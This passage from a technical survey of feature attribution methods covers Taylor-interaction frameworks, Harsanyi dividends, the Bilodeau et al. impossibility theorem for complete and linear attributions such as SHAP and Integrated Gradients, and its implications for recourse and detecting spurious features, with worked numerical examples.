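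Koriche and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on locality. Let altered inputs $z$ become less likely by a factor of $e^{-\sigma}$ for every feature that differs from $x$, so a large $\sigma$ means a small neighbourhood. The fidelity error is the average of $\frac14(g(z)-f(z))^2$. The relevance error is the average of $\frac14(f(x)-f(z))^2$ over only those $z$ with $g(z) = g(x)$, and measures how far the model's output varies among cases that the explanation treats alike. They prove that

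$$\text{relevance error} \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

Because $g(x) = f(x)$, the two squared differences are equal whenever $g(z) = g(x)$. The condition $g(z) = g(x)$ holds whenever the $k$ features in the explanation keep their values, which happens with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$. With five features, the factor $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ is 32 if all inputs are equally likely and 1.9 if $\sigma = 2$.

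In their experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, because it doesn't have to match $f$ at $x$. But it didn't match the model's prediction at $x$, the input being explained, and its relevance error was consistently higher. A better average fit therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation of that prediction.

Zhang, Han, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest extending local function approximation beyond input features. They hypothesise, without proof, that methods for scoring training examples approximate the model's weights as a function of the training data, and that methods for scoring the model's internal parts approximate its predictions as a function of those parts. One existing method, Datamodels, fits a linear model to predict the effect of leaving out training examples, but it approximates the original model's output, not its weights.

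A local fit can also be perfect and still provide very little information about the model's outputs on nearby inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that if a user knows only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one input doesn't rule out any pattern of predictions on other inputs. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows limits on the model's slope and curvature. Suppose a user knows that the small model returns 14 at $(2,1)$ and has the gradient $(11,8)$ there. Without further assumptions, the output at $(2.1,1)$ could be anything. If the user also knows that the second derivative in $x_1$ never exceeds 4 in size along this step, the output must lie within 0.02 of 15.1. The actual output is 15.12.

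## Methods as ways of sharing out Taylor terms

A gradient and a limit on curvature predict a model's output near one input. A Taylor expansion reaches further because it uses derivatives of every order. It writes a smooth model as a sum of simple terms such as $3x_1$ and $2x_1^2x_2$. Deng, Zou and colleagues described seven attribution methods as different ways of sharing out these terms among the features in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020). They extended the list to fourteen in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), and revised the formula and many of the verdicts in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023).

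The framework covers methods that explain a difference between two outputs. It therefore leaves out the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation.

### Independent effects and interaction effects

Expand $f$ around the baseline $b$. Each term has the form

$$I(\kappa) = \frac{1}{\kappa_1!\cdots\kappa_d!}\;\frac{\partial^{\,\kappa_1+\dots+\kappa_d} f(b)}{\partial x_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\partial x_d^{\kappa_d}}\;(x_1-b_1)^{\kappa_1}\cdots(x_d-b_d)^{\kappa_d}$$

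The exponent $\kappa_i$ is the degree of feature $i$ in the term. Terms that contain only feature $i$ add up to its independent effect, $\psi(i)$. Terms that contain exactly the features in a larger set $S$ add up to the interaction effect $J(S)$. Together they make up the whole prediction:

$$f(x) = f(b) + \sum_i \psi(i) + \sum_{|S|>1} J(S)$$

The model $3x_1 + 2x_1^2x_2$ is its own Taylor expansion around zero. At $(2,1)$, $x_1$ has an independent effect of 6 and $x_2$ has none, and their interaction effect is 8. In the interaction term, $x_1$ has degree 2 and $x_2$ has degree 1.

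Deng and colleagues then write the score of feature $i$ as a weighted sum of all the effects:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\psi(j) + \sum_{|S|>1} w_{i,S}\,J(S)$$

Methods differ only in the weights they use to share out the Taylor terms. The formula restricts a method only if its weights are fixed in advance, since weights that could change with the model would fit almost any scores. Deng and colleagues argue that a system covering more methods is more likely to reflect what generates the scores, but the number of methods covered is weak evidence for this when the formula has so many adjustable weights.

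### The link to the Harsanyi dividend

The interaction effect equals a quantity that John Harsanyi introduced in 1963 for bargaining games. The Harsanyi dividend of a group is what its members achieve together beyond what all the smaller groups inside it already account for. With baseline removal, it is

$$H(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

For the small model this gives $14 - 6 - 0 + 0 = 8$.

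Setting the features outside $T$ to their baseline values makes every Taylor term that contains one of them zero and leaves the other terms unchanged. So $v(T)$ equals $f(b)$ plus the effects of all the groups inside $T$. The Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers that add up to $v(T)$ in this way for every $T$, so $H(S) = J(S)$. These dividends are also the parts that baseline removal produces in the functional decomposition of Gevaert and Saeys.

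Describing Integrated Gradients as a way of sharing out effects requires splitting each interaction effect into its Taylor terms. For example, the interaction effect of $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline is $1 - 1 = 0$, but Integrated Gradients gives the scores $(1/3, -1/3)$, which can't be shares of zero. The scores come from sharing out the two terms separately, with $x_1$ getting two thirds of the first term and one third of the second, and $x_2$ getting the rest. The 2023 paper therefore also gives the formula with a weight $w_{i,\kappa}$ for each term $I(\kappa)$. In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues state the family only in terms of whole interaction effects, which doesn't quite hold for Integrated Gradients.

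### How three methods divide the interaction

Occlusion removes feature $i$, which deletes every term that contains it. The feature's score is therefore the full sum of those terms, which is why both features of the small model got the whole 8.

The Shapley value is computed by adding the features in random order. An interaction effect appears when the last member of its group $S$ is added. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share, $1/|S|$ of the effect, which is 4 in the small model.

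For Integrated Gradients, consider a term of total degree $k$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. Differentiating the term with respect to $x_i$ and multiplying by $x_i - b_i$ gives $\kappa_i\,\alpha^{k-1}I(\kappa)$. The integral from 0 to 1 is

$$\frac{\kappa_i}{k}\,I(\kappa)$$

so each feature gets a share in proportion to its degree. This explains the two-to-one split of the 8.

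Deng and colleagues give an example with three features. A classifier's score for "study room" rises by 3 if a photograph contains a book, and by another 2 if it contains a book, a desk and a lamp together. The Shapley value gives the book $3 + 2/3$ and the other two objects $2/3$ each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the others 2 each, so its attributions total 9 although the output is 5.

### Three principles and fourteen verdicts

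The 2023 paper defines faithfulness as a fair division of the terms and proposes three principles:

- Low approximation error: the terms that a method ignores should add up to almost nothing.
- No unrelated allocation: a feature should get credit only from terms that contain it.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each term should add up to the whole term.

The framework has no theorem about robustness. These are the verdicts:

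| Method | What a feature receives | Low error | No unrelated | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | its first-order term | no | yes | yes |
| LRP-ε on ReLU networks | its first-order term | no | yes | yes |
| Grad-CAM | first-order terms of units in a convolutional layer | no | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | all of every term containing it | yes | yes | no |
| Prediction Difference | the same, averaged over baselines | yes | yes | no |
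| Occlusion by patches | all of every term containing any feature in its patch | yes | no | no |
| Integrated Gradients | shares by degree | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected Gradients | the same, averaged over baselines | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | equal shares | yes | yes | yes |
| Deep SHAP | equal shares, layer by layer | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | shares by degree, layer by layer | yes | yes | yes |
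| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | shares by degree within positive and negative groups, which split mixed terms equally | yes | yes | yes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition | positive contributors share everything | yes | no | yes |
| LRP-αβ | positive and negative contributors each share a multiple of everything | yes | no | yes |

Deep Taylor Decomposition can assign a feature an effect that is unrelated to it. For a unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ at $(2,1)$, the independent effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and $-1$. The method gives the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ and zero to $x_2$, so the score for $x_1$ includes the negative effect of $x_2$.

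For the five methods DeepLIFT (both rules), Deep SHAP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and LRP-αβ, the theorems treat one unit as the output and the layer before it as the input. They don't cover a whole network, and a pass for one layer need not carry over. Consider two networks that compute the same function, in an example of the kind that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

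At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for the left network and $(2, -1)$ for the right network. Subtracting the right network from the left gives a network that outputs zero for every input. This network has no Taylor terms to share out, but DeepLIFT gives it the scores $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The rule satisfies every principle at each layer but violates one on the network as a whole.

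### The verdicts depend on where the expansion starts

The table's entry for gradient × input is wrong if the expansion starts at the baseline. That expansion gives $x_1$ a first-order term of $3x_1 = 6$, while gradient × input gives 22. The proof expands around the input, where the gradient is $(11, 8)$ and the first-order terms are 22 and 8. Elsewhere in the 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues switched to the baseline, which they called the more standard choice, but they kept the input for this proof.

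Gradient × input can also be written as an expansion around a zero baseline, with different weights. Differentiating a term with respect to $x_i$ and multiplying by $x_i$ multiplies the term by its degree in $x_i$, so $w_{i,\kappa} = \kappa_i$. In the small model, $x_1$ gets $6 + 2\times 8 = 22$ and $x_2$ gets 8. These weights leave out no terms, but the attributions from a term of total degree $k$ add up to $k$ times that term. The method therefore passes low approximation error and fails complete allocation, the reverse of the published verdict.

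Moving the starting point changes the effects themselves. The table below splits the difference $f(x) - f(0)$ for the small model:

| Effect | Expansion around the baseline | Expansion around the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 6 | 14 |
| $x_2$ alone | 0 | 8 |
| Interaction | 8 | −8 |
| Sum | 14 | 14 |

The occlusion scores, $(14, 8)$, are the independent effects in the right-hand column. Deng and colleagues described occlusion this way in 2020, when they expanded around the input and criticised the method for ignoring interactions. In 2023 they expanded around the baseline instead, which leaves the scores unchanged, and criticised the method for counting interactions several times.

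The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients don't have this problem because their sharing rules give the same scores from either end. For the Shapley value, the right-hand column gives $14 - 4 = 10$ and $8 - 4 = 4$.

Some other verdicts changed between versions too. In 2020, LRP-ε passed the criterion of low approximation error and gradient × input failed it, although a footnote in the same paper says the two are equivalent. In 2021, Deng and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM met every criterion, because the layers it explains, those after the final feature maps, are usually close to linear. In 2023 it failed low approximation error because it uses only first-order terms. The error from leaving out higher-order terms depends on the network, so neither verdict can hold for all networks.

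The third principle also changed. Until 2023 it required an unbiased baseline. Integrated Gradients failed this requirement because, with a black image as the baseline, it gives black pixels no credit even when they make up the object.

### Experiments with truncated expansions

Deng and colleagues checked the formulas by comparing each method's actual scores with scores rebuilt from Taylor terms. They used only first- and second-order terms because the number of terms grows too fast to compute them all. They tested a second-order polynomial, a three-layer fully connected network and, in 2020 only, a three-layer convolutional network, all trained on images of handwritten digits. Both networks had sigmoid units.

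| Method | Polynomial (2023) | Fully connected (2023) | Convolutional (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2.46% | 13.17% |
| Occlusion, 2×2 patches | 0 | 2.36% | 21.22% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% | 40.29% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% | – |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% | – |

The low errors are less impressive than they look. A second-order polynomial equals its own second-order expansion, so the errors in that column could only come from computing integrals numerically. Gradient × input has zero error everywhere because both sides of the comparison are the same formula. The remaining evidence comes from six methods on one network. The 2023 baselines were the inputs plus random noise, whereas practitioners often use a distant baseline such as a black image.

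The 2020 figures also average squared relative errors, so 40.29% corresponds to a typical error of about 63% of the size of the scores. Deng and colleagues explain the error by the higher-order terms that the expansion leaves out. The second-order expansion's error in predicting the change in output averaged 42% for the convolutional network and 8.4% for the fully connected one. Across images, this error correlated at 0.72 with the error for Integrated Gradients. The explanation is plausible, but it means the theory has had no close numerical check on a convolutional network.

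They also used infidelity, where lower is better, to test whether second-order terms improve an explanation. Adding these terms lowered infidelity from 0.48 to 0.27 on the sigmoid convolutional network, but only from 0.84 to 0.75 on the softplus one, which more closely resembles networks in common use.

In a 2023 comparison of the principles with existing tests, methods that met all three principles usually had lower infidelity on digit images. On two large ImageNet classifiers, they were also slightly better at placing their top-ranked pixels inside a hand-drawn box around the object.

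This agreement is weak evidence for the particular principles. Gradient × input met none of the 2020 principles, and occlusion by patches partly met one. Under the 2023 principles, gradient × input met two and occlusion by patches met one, which reversed their order. Both papers nevertheless reported that their principles agreed with the tests. The results support Integrated Gradients and its relatives more than they support either list of principles.

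### Networks without a Taylor series

Most image classifiers use ReLUs, and a ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Away from the kink, its Taylor expansion describes only the linear piece containing the expansion point. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is zero at and around a baseline of $(0,0)$, so all its derivatives there are zero and the Taylor series gives an output of zero at $(2,1)$, where the actual output is 2.

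Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest that softplus networks can give insight into ReLU networks. But softplus has derivatives of every order without having a series that converges everywhere. For $\frac1\beta\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, the series around a point $z_0$ converges only up to a distance of

$$\sqrt{z_0^2 + \pi^2/\beta^2}$$

In the example, $z$ goes from $-1$ to 2, a distance of 3. For $\beta = 1$, the limit is 3.30, so the series converges at the input, but only narrowly. For $\beta = 10$, which approximates the ReLU much more closely, the limit is 1.05 and the series diverges at the input. As $\beta$ grows, the limit shrinks toward the distance between the baseline and the kink.

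Sigmoid networks have a similar limit, and grouping the terms by feature makes it stricter. For example, suppose a sigmoid unit receives $x_1 - x_2$ at $(5,4)$, with a zero baseline. The total input is 1, which is inside the limit of $\pi$, so the ordinary series converges. But the independent effect of $x_1$ uses the series at 5, where the true value is 0.993 but the partial sums are 1.75, −0.85, 5.66, −10.81 and continue to grow in magnitude. A unit with thousands of inputs can easily have large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, so this problem is unlikely to be rare.

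Part of the theory, the results for occlusion and Shapley values, holds for every model if Harsanyi dividends replace the Taylor sums, because dividends need only the model's outputs. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(2,1)$, the dividends are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1 for the pair. Giving the pair's dividend in full to both features yields the correct occlusion scores, $(2, 1)$, and splitting it equally yields the correct Shapley values, $(1.5, 0.5)$.

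Integrated Gradients gives $(4/3, 2/3)$ here, so $x_1$ gets one third of the pair's dividend and $x_2$ gets two thirds. There are no degrees to explain this split. For a smooth model whose series diverges, one could use a polynomial that closely matches the model and its slopes between the baseline and the input, since the sharing rule is exact for polynomials. But many polynomials would match closely enough, and their terms differ, so the terms would no longer be a fixed property of the network.

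### Do the principles assume their conclusion?

If a method shares out every Taylor term completely, its scores must add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. The principles therefore require completeness, and a method that was never meant to divide the output will fail them. Occlusion, for example, gives exactly the drop in output when one feature is removed. It fails complete allocation because its scores don't divide up the prediction, which is a fault only if the user wanted them to.

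The principles also overlap, because the formal definition of complete allocation applies to every term of the expansion, including those a method ignores. Read literally, this definition makes low approximation error redundant, and gradient × input, LRP-ε and Grad-CAM should fail complete allocation as well. The table lists them as passing because it applies the definition only to the terms they use.

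The principles also don't narrow the choice very much. All three together still allow the absurd scores $(100, -86)$ for the small model that completeness alone allowed. These scores result from giving $x_1$ its independent effect of 6 plus 11.75 times the interaction, and giving $x_2$ $-10.75$ times the interaction. No term goes to an unrelated feature, and the shares of each term add up to the whole term. The principles determine the scores only when there are no interactions, which is also when most of these methods agree.

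Deng and colleagues describe the principles as one perspective among many and don't claim that a method meeting them is ideal. In their 2025 survey, they are similarly cautious about unification in general. A method that fits many frameworks is more likely to be theoretically sound, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee faithfulness in practice.

A user still has to choose between equal shares, as in the Shapley value, and shares by degree, as in Integrated Gradients. In 2021, Deng and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients when the features are sums that partners invest in a joint venture, because a partner who puts in more deserves more, and the Shapley value when they are neighbouring pixels. In their example, $x_1x_2^2 + x_1^3x_2 + x_1^2x_2x_3^2$ at $(10, 2, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives 1,593.3 to $x_1$ and 566.7 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives 1,086.7 to each.

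The features' exponents, not their values, determine their shares of each term. When $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 2$, the term $x_1x_2^2$ equals 40, and Integrated Gradients gives 26.7 of it to $x_2$, although $x_1$ is five times as large.

The amounts do matter when a model first adds up its features. In the earlier example, Integrated Gradients split $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ five to one. The expansion has terms worth 125, 75, 15 and 1, in which $x_1$ has degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the terms where $x_1$ has a higher degree are larger. Image classifiers also begin by adding up weighted pixels, so the 2023 warning that Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels when the baseline is black may be right for many of them, even though the sharing rule alone doesn't imply it.

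## What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any method satisfying completeness and a weak form of linearity, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing at revealing how a model responds when a feature changes. Completeness, a strength in most of the groupings so far, can therefore also be a drawback. In the paper's sense, a faithful score is one from which a user can infer the model's behaviour near the input. The 2022 preprint of the same title contains the full proofs.

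### Two axioms that fix the scores on additive models

For a baseline input $B$ drawn from some distribution, completeness becomes

$$\sum_i\phi_i(f,x) = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(B)]$$

A single baseline $b$ is the case where $B$ always equals $b$.

Linearity, in the weak form, applies only to additive models, $f(x) = f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$. It requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function, so that feature $i$ gets the score it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. With only one feature to score, completeness leaves a single possibility:

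$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f_i(B_i)]$$

The Shapley value with baseline or marginal removal meets this condition. In an additive model, adding feature $i$ to any subset replaces the average of $f_i$ with $f_i(x_i)$, so the feature's contribution to every subset equals the formula, and so does the average of these contributions. For Integrated Gradients, the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $f_i'(x_i)$, whose integral from baseline to input is $f_i(x_i)-f_i(b_i)$. Averaging this over baselines also gives the formula.

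On the two-row data from earlier, conditional removal gives $x_1$ an attribution of 0.75 in the model $x_1+x_2$ but 0.5 when the model is just $x_1$, so the theorem doesn't cover conditional SHAP values when the features are dependent.

### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

People usually read scores in order to decide between two claims about the model near $x$. The null hypothesis $H_0$ might be that slightly raising a feature does not raise the output, and the alternative $H_1$ that it does. A test $h$ takes the scores and returns the probability of deciding for the alternative. "Decide for $H_1$ if the score is positive" is one such test, but Bilodeau and colleagues allow any rule. They judge it by two numbers:

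$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f\in H_0}\left[1-h(\phi(f,x))\right],\qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f\in H_1}h(\phi(f,x))$$

Specificity is the chance of keeping a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of detecting a true alternative, each for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. Guessing therefore always gives a sum of 1, while a perfect test gives 2. (The paper's text swaps the labels of type I and type II errors, which doesn't affect the result.)

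The theorem is that for every complete and linear method and every test,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

It needs two assumptions:

- The model class is rich. Whatever a model does near $x$, the class also contains models that do the same there and something different further away.
- The baseline distribution puts some probability outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the question is about.

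Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption, but linear models do not. A straight line cannot change far from $x$ without changing near it, so a user can tell the sign of the slope $w$ from the score, $w(x-\mathbb{E}[B])$, whenever $x$ differs from the average baseline. The second assumption fails if the only baseline is a point $b$ close to $x$, because the score $f(x)-f(b)$ is then one of the local changes the user wants to know about.

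### The proof, with one feature

Suppose the model has one feature, the input is 2, and the baseline is 0 or 4 with equal probability. Completeness forces the score to be $f(2)$ minus the average of $f(0)$ and $f(4)$. Take three models made of straight pieces that join at 1 and 3:

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(2)$ | $f(3)$ | $f(4)$ | Slope at 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 5 |
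| B | −3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 5 |
| C | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

A network with three ReLUs can compute each of them. Model A, for example, is $-3+4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-1)-7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-3)$.

A test that uses only the score must have the same probability, $h(5)$, of concluding that the output rises for A and for B. The alternative is true for A, so sensitivity is at most $h(5)$. The null hypothesis is true for B, so specificity is at most $1-h(5)$, and the sum of sensitivity and specificity is at most 1.

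This pair of models is enough to prove the inequality. The same construction gives any other score $s$ if we keep the model unchanged between 1 and 3 and set $f(0)$ and $f(4)$ to $2-s$. Every score is therefore compatible with a rising, a falling and a flat model, so a very large score is no more informative than a small one. With more features, we can change each $f_i$ separately in the same way, because linearity keeps the scores from affecting one another.

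Limits on the model's output restrict how much it can be changed outside the neighbourhood. If a classifier returns probabilities and only 10% of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, changing the model there can shift the average by at most 0.1. Some pairs of scores and local behaviours then become impossible, but the inequality still holds as long as one rising and one non-rising model have the same score.

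The construction uses only additive models, on which occlusion and the Banzhaf value give exactly the same scores as SHAP when they use the same baseline or marginal removal. The argument therefore applies to them too, even though neither is complete in general. In the no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, the bad neighbourhood is chosen after the explanation, whereas this construction fixes the neighbourhood first and then changes the model outside it.

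SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, and with the same baseline they agree perfectly on the models in the proof. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to cite the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that this makes disagreement among methods unavoidable. Agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is not evidence that either has the local behaviour right. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), they gave similar results for the Lorenz-63 system, a small model of chaotic motion, when both used the average state as the baseline, as one would expect of two methods that make the same comparison.

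### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of scores. One is algorithmic recourse, where a person who received an unfavourable decision wants to know what to change. Suppose the single feature above is the number of credit accounts an applicant holds, and a higher output is better. The applicant should open a third account under model A but close one under model B. The feature scores 5 under both models, so the rule "raise features with positive scores" helps the applicant under model A and harms them under model B.

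The other use is finding spurious features. A developer may want to know whether small changes to the background of a given picture affect an image classifier's output. A high score doesn't establish that they do, since model C ignores its feature between 1 and 3 and the feature still gets a score of 5. A score of zero doesn't rule out an effect either. For $f(t)=t$ at the same input, the output and the average baseline output are both 2, so the score is zero although the slope is 1.

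A user can learn more from scores at many inputs. With one feature, if $f(x)$ equals the average output at every $x$, then $f$ is constant. Practitioners often rely on a version of this idea when they drop a feature whose absolute SHAP values have a small average over a dataset. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can go wrong even if the average is exactly zero. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and the model clearly varies with the first feature along the ring. But marginal removal also evaluates the model at points off the ring, where they chose outputs that cancel the feature's score at every data point.

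The two-row data show how outputs away from the data can hide a feature. Consider

$$f = 0.5x_1+15x_2-x_1x_2$$

which returns 0 at $(0,0)$ and 14 at $(2,1)$. At $(2,1)$, adding $x_1$ first raises the marginal value from 7 to 7.5, and adding it second lowers the value from 14.5 to 14. The average is zero, and the same happens at $(0,0)$. But at $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which the data never contain, $x_1$ gets a score of 0.5.

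Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, under marginal removal, a feature has a score of zero at every combination of values that the features can take separately if and only if the model ignores it on all those combinations. To apply this result, they recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. They also prove a version for average scores that are small but not zero, and one that applies directly to KernelSHAP, whether or not it approximates the true Shapley values well. These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns what a user can infer about the model's behavior near one input from the scores at that input.

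"Spurious" can also describe a feature's relation to the target in the data, rather than its role in the model. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. The model $x_1-x_2$ needs $x_2$ to recover the signal, although $x_2$ has no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and objects that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give them nonzero scores. At $(5,2)$ with a zero baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give $(5,-2)$. These scores describe the function correctly and mislead only if someone takes them as evidence about the target.

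### Polynomials and very small changes

The theorem places no limit on how a model's output can curve. Bilodeau and colleagues also find that, for polynomials, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. The proof assumes a baseline with mean zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result.

A quadratic shows where errors of this size come from. Let $f(t)=at+bt^2$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and let the baseline have mean 0 and variance 1. At $t=1$, the score is

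$$(a+b)-(a\cdot 0+b\cdot 1)=a$$

while the slope is $a+2b$. The two have opposite signs 35% of the time. The rate depends on the input, since it falls to 11% at $t=2$ and rises to 56% at $t=0.5$. It depends on the baseline as well. If the baseline has mean 2 and the same variance, the sign at $t=1$ is wrong 93% of the time, mostly because the input now lies below the average baseline, so an increasing function gives it a negative score. A user could correct for that by checking which side of the baseline the input is on. The range of 25% to 50% therefore belongs to a particular set-up and shouldn't be read as an error rate for models in general.

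The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For models A, B and C the gradient is 1, −1 and 0, which shows whether the output rises, falls or stays flat for a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore treat it as reliable only for very small changes. In model A, the gradient predicts the change in output exactly for any step of up to 1, but for a step of 2 it predicts a rise of 2 when the output falls by 5. A user can't tell from the gradient alone where the reliable range ends.

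### Tests on trained networks, and querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs outside constructed examples. They trained 10 neural networks on each of eight datasets, without designing any of them to fool the methods, and tested explanations on 20 examples. In these experiments, first published in 2022, SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on the recourse and spurious-feature tasks. But both tasks depend on how the model responds to a change in a feature, so they favour methods that measure slopes, as does the comparison by Potyka and colleagues.

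Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the task precisely and then querying the model. To learn whether one more credit account would raise the output, a user can run the model on the present application and on the same application with one more account. These two evaluations give the exact answer. To learn whether a feature matters anywhere in a neighbourhood, the user can change it at randomly chosen points and watch the output. If the output changes noticeably in at least 5% of the neighbourhood, 59 random queries have less than a 5% chance of missing this, because $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. Bilodeau and colleagues found that such repeated evaluations could outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

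In the additive case, a user can find how the output changes when feature $i$ moves from $x_i$ to $x_i+\delta$ by computing the feature's scores at both inputs. The difference between the scores is $f_i(x_i+\delta)-f_i(x_i)$, because the averages cancel. Running the model on both inputs gives the same difference more directly.

Querying has limits too. A random search can miss a small region, especially when many features may change at once. Querying also requires access to the model, and a refused applicant usually has only the lender's explanation.

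### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem is a worst-case result. One bad pair of models determines both a test's sensitivity and its specificity, so the two could sum to no more than 1 even if the test were right about 99% of the networks people train. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary networks than the theorem, although they cover only eight datasets.

A related reply is that trained models are not arbitrary. Taimeskhanov and Garreau showed that complete and linear scores stay close to gradient × (input − baseline) when the model has little curvature. With one feature and one baseline, the argument takes a line. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then

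$$\left|f'(x)(x-b)-\phi\right|\le\tfrac12M(x-b)^2$$

For an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and a score of 5, a user who knows that $M=1$ can conclude that the slope lies between 1.5 and 3.5. If $M=3$, it lies between −0.5 and 5.5, so the user cannot tell its sign. Scores from this family can therefore reveal local behaviour only when combined with a limit on curvature.

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for decision trees. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions that the user could not already rule out from the prediction alone. SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even additive ones, but informative if the depth is limited. For example, if a tree has one split, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, its prediction at $x$ is 1, and the feature it splits on has a SHAP value of 0.3, then at least 30% of the baseline distribution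 must lie on the other side of the split, where the output is lower. A deeper tree could have lower outputs anywhere. Even an informative explanation may not tell an applicant what to change, since it may rule out only a few patterns.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes publishing, along with the scores, a region around the input and a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ for each feature, such that no SHAP value changes by more than its tolerance within the region. Completeness helps here because the scores sum to the output minus a fixed average, so the output can change by at most $\sum_i\varepsilon_i$. If a model predicts 0.8 and each of five scores has a tolerance of 0.02, the output stays between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout the region. This guarantee doesn't depend on the individual scores, so a lender could report the range alone. The applicant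 can't learn from either the tolerances or the range which direction to move in.

### Does SHAP answer a different question?

Defenders of SHAP can also reply that it was never meant to measure local responses. Models A, B and C all return 2 at the input and −3 at both baselines, so a score of 5 correctly measures how far the prediction is above the average. This reply fits Sarpong and Commey's view that attributions are valid relative to their baselines.

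This reply seems right and is compatible with the theorem. In an additive model, the score of feature $i$ is exactly the average drop in output when a baseline value replaces $x_i$. A user may want to know this, for example when asking why one applicant's result differs from a typical applicant's. But a positive score doesn't imply that moving the feature part of the way towards the baseline would lower the output.

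*Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), which applies neural networks to small-scale atmospheric motion, suggests that the sign of a SHAP value may indicate how an output responds to a change in the input. It summarises this response by multiplying each SHAP value by the sign of the input's deviation from its baseline and averaging over the data. The average has the same sign as the slope if the model is linear, but for a nonlinear model it measures an overall tendency in the data, and the output may respond the other way at a particular input.

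### Leaving the family

Some researchers have responded by designing methods that drop one or both axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but give up completeness. They build scores from the scores of functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it.

Methods outside the family can have the same problem. In the simplest version of Taimeskhanov and Garreau's construction, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other features. If the model uses only one feature, that feature's score equals the output, which is 2 for A, B and C. Like SHAP, the method then does not show whether the output is rising or falling.

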